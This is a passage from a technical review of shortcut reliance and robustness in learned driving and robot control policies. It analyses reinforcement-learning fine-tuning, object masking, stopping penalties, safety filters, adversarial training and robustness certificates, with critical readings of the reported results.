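| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 55% fewer failures than cloning and 38% fewer than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes, its failure rate was 23% lower than cloning's, but it also covered about 11% less distance, so its failures per unit of distance were only about 14% lower. Closed-loop imitation, which learns from its own simulated runs without a safety reward, made more progress than the combined method and did not fail more often overall.

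In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress increased the distance covered with little loss of safety, while a large one worsened performance. None of these tests measured whether the policies relied less on shortcuts.

### A benchmark with changed destinations

Zhou and colleagues used their copycat test, described earlier, to compare imitation alone with imitation plus reinforcement learning. They began with 3,888 Waymo scenes and searched the road map for other reachable destinations, which produced about 9,096 test cases. A simple rule-based model controlled how other vehicles responded to the car.

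| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

These results show that the combined planner was less safe, although the paper describes it as safer. The share of cars that collided or left the road doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%. The planner learned to keep moving, and the share of cars that got stuck fell by 43.4 percentage points, but 24.6 points of that drop became collisions or road departures and only 18.8 became completed drives.

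Part of the gain in completion may be unrelated to copying, because the combined planner received the destination as an input. The imitation planner predicted six paths from past motion and the map, and the researchers used the destination only to choose the nearest one.

Multiplying the reward weights for collisions and road departures by five reduced road departures from 26.8% to 23.9% but raised collisions from 23.0% to 27.3%.

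### RAD and RAD-2

The *RAD* experiments show more clearly how the reward affects collisions. Gao and colleagues first trained a planner on 2,000 hours of human driving, then continued training it in photorealistic reconstructions of dangerous scenes, alternating reinforcement learning with imitation. On 337 test scenes, the collision rate was 22.9% with imitation alone, 14.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and 8.9% with four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation.

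Without the penalty for hitting moving road users, the collision rate was 23.8%, about the same as with imitation alone, so practice in the simulator was not enough to reduce collisions. The paper presents the method as a remedy for causal confusion, but its main comparisons do not measure how much the policy relies on the car's own motion.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result with separate figures for collisions and progress. One network proposes several paths, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, selects among them. The second network's safety reward depends on the most dangerous moment of the run, and its progress reward penalises driving too far or not far enough. The first network also learns from slower versions of paths that led towards a collision and faster versions of safe paths that fell behind.

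| Measure | Test scenes | Imitation planner | RAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 512 dangerous scenes | 53.3% | 23.4% |
| At-fault collision rate | 512 dangerous scenes | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| Average progress | 512 other scenes | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Runs with full progress | 512 other scenes | 51.6% | 73.6% |

The number of scenes with at-fault collisions fell from about 135 to 47, a drop too large to attribute to chance. But collisions and progress were measured on different scenes. RAD-2 may have driven more slowly in the dangerous scenes, and the table doesn't show how much progress it gave up there.

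The researchers also chose test scenes where their original imitation planner had performed poorly, which may exaggerate the improvement. In a second simulator, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% of 256 test scenes and a competing planner, Senna-2, in 26.9%, a difference of about five scenes. As with *RAD*, the improvement could come from handling hazards better in general rather than specifically from using fewer shortcuts.

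### The safety cost of training

A policy that learns from collisions must collide during training. If the 3,968 training scenes in *RAD* were as difficult as its test scenes, the imitation planner would collide about 900 times in its first pass through them. Gao and colleagues describe the safety risks of such training on real roads as prohibitive. The method of de Haan and colleagues needs only tens of trial runs, but even that could be too many for a car or a heavy robot arm, because some masks remove inputs that the policy needs to avoid an accident.

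Simulators remove the physical danger, but producing realistic camera images takes a lot of computation. Chitta, Packer and colleagues identify realism against computation as a central trade-off in closed-loop training in *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*. *OPTED* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning takes so much computation because it needs many exploratory steps and has to render new sensor data at each one. It instead uses a form of DAgger with a teacher that needs no rendered images.

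Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on simple lists of objects, then used it to train a camera-based policy in a world made of plain boxes. After that, they adapted the policy's vision to real images. In a photorealistic simulator, the policy averaged a driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same type of planner trained on human driving. On the most difficult scenes, however, it scored 21.6 and the planner trained on human driving scored 32.5.

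Unrealistic traffic is a harder problem. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined method. In 15 of them, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures of closed-loop imitation. Some of these collisions would not happen if the other drivers reacted, but others could reflect a real fault, such as slowing unexpectedly in a junction. *PerlAD* (2026) found that closed-loop performance improved as more of the training scenes contained traffic that reacted to the car.

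Reconstructed scenes also have visual flaws. Gao and colleagues report problems with pedestrians, low light and views that the original cameras did not record. A policy leaves the recorded path most often when it makes a mistake, so the images may be least reliable in the situations where it most needs training.

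## Correcting a trained policy while it runs

A developer can correct a policy without retraining the network by changing the planner's input or output. One method removes suspect objects from the input. Another adds a penalty while the planner generates its path. A separate safety filter can also override the finished plan.

### How CADET chooses what to mask

CADET, the source of the building-facade example, works on planners that first detect objects and then plan from the resulting list. It removes one object at a time, plans again, and measures how far the plan moves. It then gives each object a score:

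Score = Ĩ × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

Ĩ is the object's influence on the plan, divided by that of the most influential object in the scene. ρ estimates how plausibly the object could affect the driving decision, based on its position, speed, type and detection confidence. The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain (σ), and λ sets the size of the increase. CADET never masks an object with a ρ of at least 0.6. It masks any other object that scores above 0.5, then plans once more without the masked objects.

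Suppose a mailbox beside the road has an influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06. If we ignore the last factor, its score is 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, so CADET masks it. A car in the lane ahead may have nearly as much influence, but its high ρ lowers its score, so CADET doesn't mask it.

### Tests with known shortcuts

The researchers built 400 synthetic scenes and a simple artificial planner that deliberately used two shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were real shortcuts, and recall is the share of real shortcuts flagged. Stability is 1 minus the average change in the plan when the researchers insert another irrelevant object. The last column shows how often the plan changed in the right direction when a relevant object changed, for example when the car ahead braked.

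| Objects masked | Precision | Recall | Share of objects masked | Stability | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 0.82 | 69% |
| Those with high influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 38% | 0.97 | 17% |
| Those that could not plausibly matter | 0.19 | 0.91 | 67% | 0.99 | 69% |
| Those whose influence varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.84 | 16% |
| Those chosen by CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 13% | 0.97 | 69% |

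Masking by influence alone made the plans stable mainly by hiding real hazards. CADET avoided this and masked far fewer objects than masking by plausibility alone did. However, the test suits CADET well because both shortcuts were objects that usually stood clear of the car's path, which ρ is designed to detect. CADET still missed some mailboxes near the lane edge.

The paper states that masking cannot remove a true cause, but the score does not guarantee this. ρ is a product of factors that include detection confidence. If the detector is only 30% confident about a pedestrian in the road, and the other factors are at most 1, ρ cannot exceed 0.3. If that pedestrian also has the most influence on the plan, the score is at least 0.7, and CADET hides the pedestrian. Someone standing at the kerb could also have a low ρ, although a careful driver might slow down in case they step out.

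CADET also leaves the car's own speed and motion in the planner's input, so it cannot correct the best-documented driving shortcuts, including Alpamayo-1.5's reliance on motion history.

### CADET on 81 real frames

The CADET study tested only one trained planner, SparseDrive, on 81 nuScenes frames, about 40 seconds of driving. On average, relevant objects influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one, which the paper presents as evidence that the planner occasionally relies severely on irrelevant objects. But that compares the largest of dozens of values with an average, so some of the similarity is expected.

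| Measure | Original planner | With CADET's masking |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Displacement error | 0.89 m | 0.96 m |
| Open-loop collision rate | 0.00% | 0.08% |

The paper describes the displacement error as unchanged, but it rose by 7 cm, or about 8%, while the stability index rose by only 1%. A larger displacement error does not mean that the planner became less safe, but nothing in the results suggests that it became safer. A collision in one whole frame out of 81 would give a rate of 1.2%, so the 0.08% probably reflects an overlap at one or two moments of a single plan.

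Even the small gain in stability is probably overstated. Real frames have no labels showing which objects are irrelevant, so the researchers measured stability by deleting objects with a low ρ. CADET had already masked some of those objects, so deleting them changes nothing. In the synthetic scenes, the gain was 0.186 with this kind of measure, but 0.147 when the researchers inserted new objects instead.

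Masking did not noticeably weaken the planner's response to relevant objects, whose average influence stayed at 0.041. That average covers only 64 objects.

The study does not include a closed-loop test of SparseDrive, where the difference could be large. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive had a collision rate below 0.1% on nuScenes but collided in 28.0% of closed-loop NeuroNCAP tests. Whether masking would raise or lower the closed-loop rate is unknown.

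### A stopping penalty for Alpamayo-1.5

Alpamayo-1.5 often detects a stationary obstacle but gives it too little weight when planning. Cercola and colleagues therefore added a penalty for driving too far. The model generates a path by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. The researchers changed each step to

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished path, v is the adjustment the network would normally make, and Δt is the step size. E is the penalty, ∇E is the direction in which it rises fastest, and ηₖ sets the strength of the correction. The main part of E grows once the path passes a safe stopping distance:

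d_safe = d − ℓ − L − b

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half its length, L allows for the front of the car, and b is a safety buffer. If the obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the other terms are 2, 4 and 1 metres, the path should end within 13 metres. Other parts of the penalty discourage reversing, excessive speed and jerky motion.

The researchers first supplied the exact position of each obstacle. At six new CARLA sites, the share of paths entering the obstacle's footprint fell from 65.0% to 6.0%. In the closed-loop scenes where a vehicle ahead stopped and only braking could prevent contact, contacts fell from 13 of 24 to none. If the penalty had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all 13 changed results were improvements. The true contact rate with the penalty could still be as high as 11.7%.

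These results show that the network can produce a safe stop, but they provide little evidence of how much the intervention reduces the vehicle's progress. The penalty was always on, and the median closest approach to the stopped vehicle was 18 metres, far more than a driver would normally leave. Cercola and colleagues call the intervention intentionally conservative.

Results from the 273 recorded moments suggest how needless stops could arise. With exact positions supplied, path length's correlation with distance to the object rose from 0.01 to 0.68, and its correlation with the car's speed fell from 0.65 to 0.18. The paper presents this as restoring the obstacle's control over the path, but none of these objects required the car to brake, and ending the path before a parked car is a mistake if the lane is clear.

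### Estimating the hazard from the model's own features

Exact positions are available only in a simulator, so Cercola and colleagues trained small add-on models that use Alpamayo-1.5's internal image features to estimate whether an obstacle is present and how far away it is. The table shows results at the new CARLA sites.

| Source of the hazard estimate | Average distance error | Hazards detected | Paths entering the footprint |
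|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | 65.0% |
| Summary of the whole wide-angle image | 3.28 m | 55% | 28.6% |
| The same, with a telephoto camera added | 2.43 m | 66% | 18.5% |
| Attention over regions of the wide-angle image | 2.21 m | 81% | 11.7% |
| Exact position supplied | 0 m | – | 6.0% |

Summarising the whole image discards much of the information about where things are, and the resulting estimates placed nearby obstacles too far away. If an obstacle 8 metres ahead appears to be 11 metres away, the penalty lets the path run 3 metres too far. The attention model keeps the spatial information and removes most of this error.

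If the detector wrongly reports a hazard on an empty road, the penalty shortens the path to avoid an obstacle that is not there, because the distance model returns a number even when the road is empty. At the familiar CARLA sites, the whole-image version shortened paths on clear roads by an average of 4.63 metres. The attention version did not shorten them at all, but the test at the new sites included only 12 empty scenes.

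On a separate set of scenes, a visual detector found 71% of hazards and signaled a stop in 11% of ordinary scenes. When the penalty was also triggered by written reasoning that called for caution, these figures rose to 87% and 18%. False alarms matter more because a car plans repeatedly. If each plan had an independent 11% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten plans would be 69%. Errors in successive images are not independent, so a real car might have fewer separate false alarms but longer needless stops.

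The detector trained on CARLA images also could no longer tell scenes with a hazard from scenes without one in the simulator used for the closed-loop tests. Retraining it on the new images improved detection and distance estimates, but it was still better at telling vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A penalty triggered by every vehicle ahead would make the car brake in normal traffic. The fall from 13 contacts to none therefore applies only to the version with exact positions.

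### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves path generation alone and checks the result. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its three parts: a monitor that calculates a safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how to intervene. In the simplest form,

action = the policy's action if the margin exceeds a threshold, and the fallback otherwise

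A filter designed by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, limits the car's speed v using a forward radar:

v·T + v²/(2a) ≤ d − d_min

where d is the distance to the object ahead, T is a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a is braking of 4 m/s², and d_min is a 2-metre gap. With the lorry from the first section 25 metres ahead, the limit is about 12 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can continue for now, while one travelling at 20 has to brake immediately. The filter thus uses speed to decide when braking is necessary, without treating low speed as evidence that the road ahead is blocked.

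A filter can therefore prevent some of the harm from a shortcut that nobody has identified, but it needs reliable information about the road. The requirements listed in *Physical AI* include up-to-date estimates of the system's state with justified error bounds, physically possible corrective actions, and a fallback if the calculation fails.

| | Masking | Stopping penalty | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
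| Needs to know | Which detected objects could matter | Whether a stationary obstacle blocks the path, and where | The car's state, nearby hazards and how they may move |
| Access to the planner | Its object list and planning stage | Its path-generation steps | Only its proposed action or path |
| Counters reliance on the car's own speed | No | For stationary obstacles ahead | For hazards that the monitor covers |
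| Main risk | Hiding a real hazard | Stopping for a false alarm | Braking needlessly or getting stuck |

Some filters use a mathematical function to identify states from which the system can remain safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that these functions generally cover only part of the safe region, so the filter may intervene when there is no danger. Filters also differ in how early they intervene. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared a filter that looks ahead with one that reacts to distance alone on a real robot arm. The look-ahead filter began correcting 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the arm's closest approach to the obstacle, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the distance-based filter. The arm avoided collisions with both filters but moved more smoothly with the look-ahead filter.

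A learned filter could itself rely on shortcuts. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues trained a detector to recognise dangerous states and hand control to a second policy (*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, 2020). Such a detector can fail under new conditions, as Alpamayo-1.5's hazard detector did.

### What filters cost in progress

*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured the trade-off on the Fail2Drive routes, using the SparseDriveV2 planner with its weights unchanged. A rule-based check rejected unsafe paths, and the car braked if no acceptable path remained. The researchers then added better scene detection and recovery manoeuvres, such as steering around an obstacle or reversing, chosen by a vision-language model.

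| Additions to the planner | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Check and better detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Check, better detection and recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Check and recovery manoeuvres, with exact scene information | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of collisions but lowered the success rate by 3.4 points. Better detection reduced collisions and raised the success rate, because it found missed hazards and removed false ones. Compared with braking and waiting, recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destination but nearly tripled collisions.

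Other filters lowered the success rate more. On 160 of the routes, it fell from 63.8% to 55.6% with a filter that braked whenever the car broke a safe-distance rule, and to 48.8% with one that adjusted speed along the planned path. A filter could replace the original path only with one that had a higher PDMS-based score, which may explain some of these poor results. In one scene with animals crossing, the safe-distance filter would have braked, but the original path scored higher, so the car drove on.

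Hu and colleagues show how a reward for progress affects the balance between avoiding collisions and completing routes. Their full system adjusts VAD's path, rejects paths that would come too close to other road users, and limits speed by radar. Over 220 Bench2Drive routes, it cut collisions from 117 to 97 and raised average route completion from 55.7% to 71.5%. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the reward for progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 but lowered completion from 75.2% to 57.6%. Collisions per kilometre also fell, but Hu and colleagues caution that stalled cars may never have reached the dangerous part of the route. Removing the check on distance to other road users raised collisions from 10 to 17. Distance driven barely changed, so this is better evidence that the check prevents collisions.

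That check relies on VAD's own predictions of how others will move, so it can have the same errors as the planner. Requiring clearance from every reasonably likely movement, instead of only the most likely one, would be safer, but it raised the share of moments with no acceptable path from 11.2% to 22.6%.

The effect of a correction on performance also depends on the scenes. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, added basic safeguards to a camera-based planner, including one that held a stationary car until its path was clear. In 3,625 five-second scenes, the number with an at-fault collision or a road departure fell from 103 to 90, but collisions alone fell only from 11 to 10. The mean score, which measures progress and is zero after such an incident, fell from 0.936 to 0.924 because held cars lagged behind the human drivers. On a hidden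 test set of 1,000 scenes, the same safeguards raised the score from 0.921 to 0.971. Letting held cars creep forward when a camera detector found free space recovered the lost progress and halved the number of scenes in which a following vehicle ran into the held car.

A filter also changes what the policy observes next. If it stops the car, a policy that has learned to link low speed with waiting may stay stopped after the danger has passed. *AutoAgent0* describes a car that braked for an obstacle under the speed-adjusting filter, then stalled and ran out of time, though the paper does not identify the cause of the stall. Training the policy with the filter could help. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower long-run performance if the policy trains and runs under it. The driving planners in these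 tests had trained without their filters, so that guarantee does not apply to them.

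## Whether robustness results from image classification hold in closed-loop control

Much of the research on spurious features and robustness comes from image classification, where a wrong label for one photograph has no effect on the next. Khani and Liang's theorem likewise compares models on fixed test inputs. A control policy's mistakes change its later inputs, so a result from classification may not hold in control. The table lists four such results and how well each one holds there.

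| Result in image classification | In closed-loop control |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images | Holds: robots and simulated cars also performed worse |
| Reweighting groups or retraining the last layer reduces reliance on spurious features | Untested in the driving and robot-arm studies above, except in related forms |
| A certificate limits the effect of a perturbation on one prediction | Holds with changes: the proof has to cover the whole run |
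| Scores on image benchmarks predict robustness elsewhere | Fails for several common scores, though one less common score looks promising |

### What adversarial training optimises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the most damaging small change to each example:

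(1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + μ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all μ with ‖μ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label, and μ is the change to the image. For images, ε is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel, measured in steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People can barely see a change of 8 steps. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so a common approximation moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

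*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to illustrate how adversarial training lowers accuracy. Ordinary training easily exceeds 96% accuracy on it, while a leading adversarial method reached 89%.

This training discourages a network from using any feature that a tiny change to the image could reverse. Most of the shortcuts in driving and robotics are not like that. Switching on a dashboard light changes its pixels by far more than 8 steps, and a speed reading is not part of the image at all. A network could be robust in this sense and still brake only when the light comes on.

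### A robot that follows a person

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested the trade-off on a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognised gestures that made the robot start or stop following. A second network mapped 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movements.

The researchers trained the gesture network with ε set to 0 (ordinary training), 1 and 2. Its accuracy on validation images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%, respectively. Across seven test scenarios with the real robot, the three versions misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures, counting only mistakes that switched the robot on or off. The drop in accuracy at ε = 1 had no visible effect on the robot, but the further drop at ε = 2 had a large effect.

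For the movement network, the researchers replaced small changes to each example with whole regions of possible readings. In the mildest version, a region contained readings in which three neighbouring laser beams measured less than 20 cm, and the network was not to drive forward anywhere in it. Stricter versions covered more readings. The training loss was

ordinary loss + λ × average worst-case loss over the regions

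where λ sets the weight of the safety rule. The researchers used an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so that the finished network came with a guarantee.

| Training | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network trained in the ordinary way did best, but an attack on its laser readings could make it choose to drive forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The other three networks were immune to such attacks.

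With seven scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 5, but not the difference between 7 and 0. The table measures only task performance. A scenario counted as failed if the robot did not manoeuvre correctly throughout, and the paper does not report how often the robot hit something. The results therefore show that the guarantee made the robot less useful, but not that it caused more collisions.

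Lechner and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that the average loss outside the protected regions is at least as high as inside them, and argue that the added errors cluster near the regions' borders. The networks trained at levels 1 and 2 failed only while moving forward, close to those borders. Both failed in the narrow hallway and when driving around boxes.

### Newer training methods and simulated driving

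In the 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 networks on three tasks to test whether newer techniques had removed the trade-off. The techniques were larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, different training settings, and a method that also perturbs the network's weights.

Only the driving task was closed-loop. Networks learned from a human driver to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image, then steered a simulated car. For each network and each value of ε from 0 to 8, the researchers ran 100 drives each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training data covered only summer and winter. The researchers counted a crash when the car left the road.

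Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. None of the networks trained adversarially at the larger values of ε drove safely, although a larger network and a vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn. Resistance to tiny pixel changes did not help the networks handle the much larger changes between seasons.

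The reported crashes all occurred in ordinary drives, so the experiment measures how much adversarial training worsens ordinary driving but not how many crashes it might prevent under attack. The driving networks were also small, with at most 7.7 million parameters.

Size mattered a great deal in the gesture task. The table shows some results from retraining whole networks on the robot's gesture images. Accuracy under attack can exceed ordinary accuracy because the researchers measured accuracy under attack on the validation images and ordinary accuracy on newly collected ones.

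| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, ε = 8, weights also perturbed | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Adversarial training did not reduce the large transformer's ordinary accuracy. That accuracy was still about five points below that of the best network with ordinary training, and just below the 90% that seemed necessary based on the earlier robot tests.

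Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude. Whether their numbers support this depends on what counts as the gain. For the ResNet50 in the table, accuracy under attack rose by 75 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 25, so the gain in robustness was larger than the loss. The conclusion fits better if the gain is the improvement from the newer techniques. In the third task, a laser-based version of the follow robot, the strictest safety level lowered accuracy by 31 points and a wider network recovered 2. At the next level down, accuracy fell by 7 points and the wider network again recovered about 2, so the loss was about three times the recovery.

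The practical conclusion is better supported than the ratio. In the closed-loop driving test, networks with ordinary training drove best overall across the four conditions. The gesture results suggest that large networks might narrow the gap, but the study did not test networks that large in driving.

### Adversaries that disturb the car's actions

An adversary can also act during a drive instead of altering recorded images. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained two networks in alternation. One controlled a simulated car as it kept or changed lanes on an empty three-lane road, and the other disturbed the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values.

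In the usual form of this game, the adversary's reward is the opposite of the driver's. Ma and colleagues found that this adversary nearly always used the largest disturbance available. Some drivers became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and some learned to handle only that one kind of disturbance. The researchers therefore gave the adversary a bonus for using less than the maximum disturbance. They also trained each network against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest behaviour.

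The study compared the four combinations with ordinary reinforcement learning in 500 drives per test, including tests with slower steering and different axle positions. Most of the adversarial methods lowered both driving efficiency and safety. Combining the bonus with averaged opponents improved safety in the steering and axle tests and reduced efficiency only slightly. When a newly trained adversary disturbed the car, the policy trained with this combination never left the road, while the performance of the ordinary policy deteriorated quickly.

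This result is better evidence of a possible benefit than the image-based studies, because the test included the disturbances that the training was meant to counter. But it is narrow, because the road had no other vehicles and the policy received its exact position, speed and heading instead of camera images.

### What sets the size of the trade-off

The robot studies show that robustness can substantially reduce performance, but they don't explain why some systems lose more than others. Researchers have explained this for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control action and noise.

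Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, studied how a vehicle estimates its state from a camera. At each step, an estimator predicts the state from its previous estimate, compares the prediction with the camera's measurement, and corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the difference. A larger K gives the camera more weight.

Suppose the quantity to estimate has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to its previous value, so the prediction is always zero. If the camera's noise has variance R, the mean squared error is

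(1 − K)² + K²R

With R = 1, the error is smallest at K = 0.5, where it is 0.5. At K = 0.25 it is 0.625. If rain increases R to 4, the error rises to 1.25 with K = 0.5 but only to 0.81 with K = 0.25. The error grows with R at a rate of K², so making the estimator less sensitive to camera noise means lowering K below 0.5, which makes it less accurate in clear weather.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that reducing the sensitivity of a linear estimator of this type below that of the most accurate one always increases the error. For the full loop of estimation and control, they show the trade-off only in numerical examples. In one, a simulated vehicle followed a set path more closely with the standard estimator under the expected noise, but did better with a less sensitive estimator when the noise variance was 25 times higher.

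The cautious estimator is robust because it relies less on the camera and more on its prediction of the vehicle's motion. Removing a motion shortcut from a driving policy is meant to make the policy rely more on the camera, so it may also make the policy more sensitive to poor images, as in the blur test on the *GWMDriveVLA* planner.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, calculated limits on the performance loss. For a linear system, they compared the best controller for random noise alone with one designed for both random noise and an adversary. When only random noise is present, the robust controller's performance loss falls roughly as 1/γ⁴, where a larger γ means the design allows for a weaker adversary. The loss also depends on four properties of the system.

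| Property | What it describes | When robustness costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | How strongly the controls can move the system in every direction | When some directions are hard to control |
| Response to disturbances | How far disturbances move the system under its ordinary controller | When they move it a long way |
| Observability | How well the measurements reveal the system's state | When part of the state is hard to infer |
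| Stability | How quickly errors die out | When they barely die out |

The upper limits can be far too high. In a simple estimation example, the upper limit followed the same trend as the true cost but exceeded it by several orders of magnitude. The simulations give more direct evidence of the trade-off, which was most severe when a system was both hard to control and hard to observe. When the task was to balance a pole using a camera, the trade-off worsened as the camera tracked a lower point on the pole, which reveals less about the pole's motion.

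*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) reports a similar pattern for controllers learned from data. As the tracked point moved lower and the measurements became noisier, the controllers could recover the pole from a smaller range of angles.

These results suggest another drawback of removing a speed input. If a policy receives only single images, part of the car's state becomes hard to observe without that input. In a linear system, this would mean giving up more performance to gain robustness. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same holds for a neural network that receives video.

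### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Two common remedies for spurious features in classification start by sorting examples into groups. Each group combines one value of the spurious feature with one correct answer, such as water birds photographed on land. Group reweighting gives rare groups more weight in training, or minimises the loss of the group where it is highest. A network can then no longer do well in training by being right only on examples where the spurious feature predicts the correct answer.

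Last-layer retraining is meant for networks that represent the right feature but give it too little weight. The network converts an image x into a list of internal features, φ(x), and its last layer calculates a weighted sum, w·φ(x). The method keeps φ fixed and learns new weights w from a small dataset in which the spurious feature does not predict the answer. This takes little computation, but it cannot help if φ(x) lacks the feature that should determine the answer.

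The 100-frame stop shows how reweighting could help a policy. The 99 predictions in that stop fall into three groups, according to the previous action and the correct action.

| Previous action, right action | Frames in the recording | Copying policy's error | Image policy's error | Frames when the copying policy drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, drive | 89 | 0% | 5% | 89 |
| Drive, brake | 1 | 100% | 5% | 10 |
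| Brake, brake | 9 | 0% | 5% | 0 |

Copying has an error of about 1% on the recording. If each group counts equally, the error of copying rises to 33% and the error of the image-based policy stays at 5%, so training would favour the image-based policy.

The last column shows one reason why this is harder in control. The share of frames in each group depends on which policy is driving, so no fixed set of weights is right for every policy. Minimising the worst group's error avoids part of this problem. If q_g is the share of frames in group g and e_g is the error there, then

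Σ q_g e_g ≤ max e_g

for any shares at all. The inequality protects against a change in the shares only if each e_g stays the same. But most of the copying policy's "drive, brake" frames are views that the expert never recorded, where the error could be much higher than in training.

Consecutive frames are also not independent, so a rare group may consist of many frames from very few events. Giving those frames a large weight could lead a network to memorise the events. Speed, steering and braking are continuous, so someone also has to decide how to divide them into groups. Reweighting has no effect on a group with no examples, such as "brake, drive" in this recording.

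Last-layer retraining is difficult to apply to policies that generate a path in several steps. Alpamayo-1.5 represented stationary obstacles but gave them too little weight, an error that last-layer retraining might otherwise correct. Because the model builds its path through repeated adjustments, no single weighted sum links its internal features to braking.

The driving and robot-arm studies discussed so far did not apply either method in its standard form. The closest method is Wen and colleagues' remedy for copying, which gives more weight to frames where the expert's action changes. It improved closed-loop driving in CARLA and does not require hand-defined groups. This result supports reweighting, but only for one kind of shortcut, whose rare cases are easy to recognise from the actions alone.

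### Certificates for one prediction and for a whole run

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against attacks that it did not try. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can reduce the probability of a correct answer below a stated limit. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and records how often each answer occurs. If the right answer has probability p under this noise, then after any perturbation of size B its probability is at least

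Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input. With p = 0.99 and B equal to σ, the right answer keeps a probability of at least 0.91.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this proof fails for a policy. The proof assumes that the attack moves the whole noise distribution by a fixed amount without changing its shape. In a control task, an attacker can observe how the policy reacts to the noise at one step and use that to choose the next perturbation. For example, an attacker might leave the first observation alone and alter the second only if the noise in the first was positive. Half of the joint distribution over the two steps then moves and the other half does not, which changes its shape.

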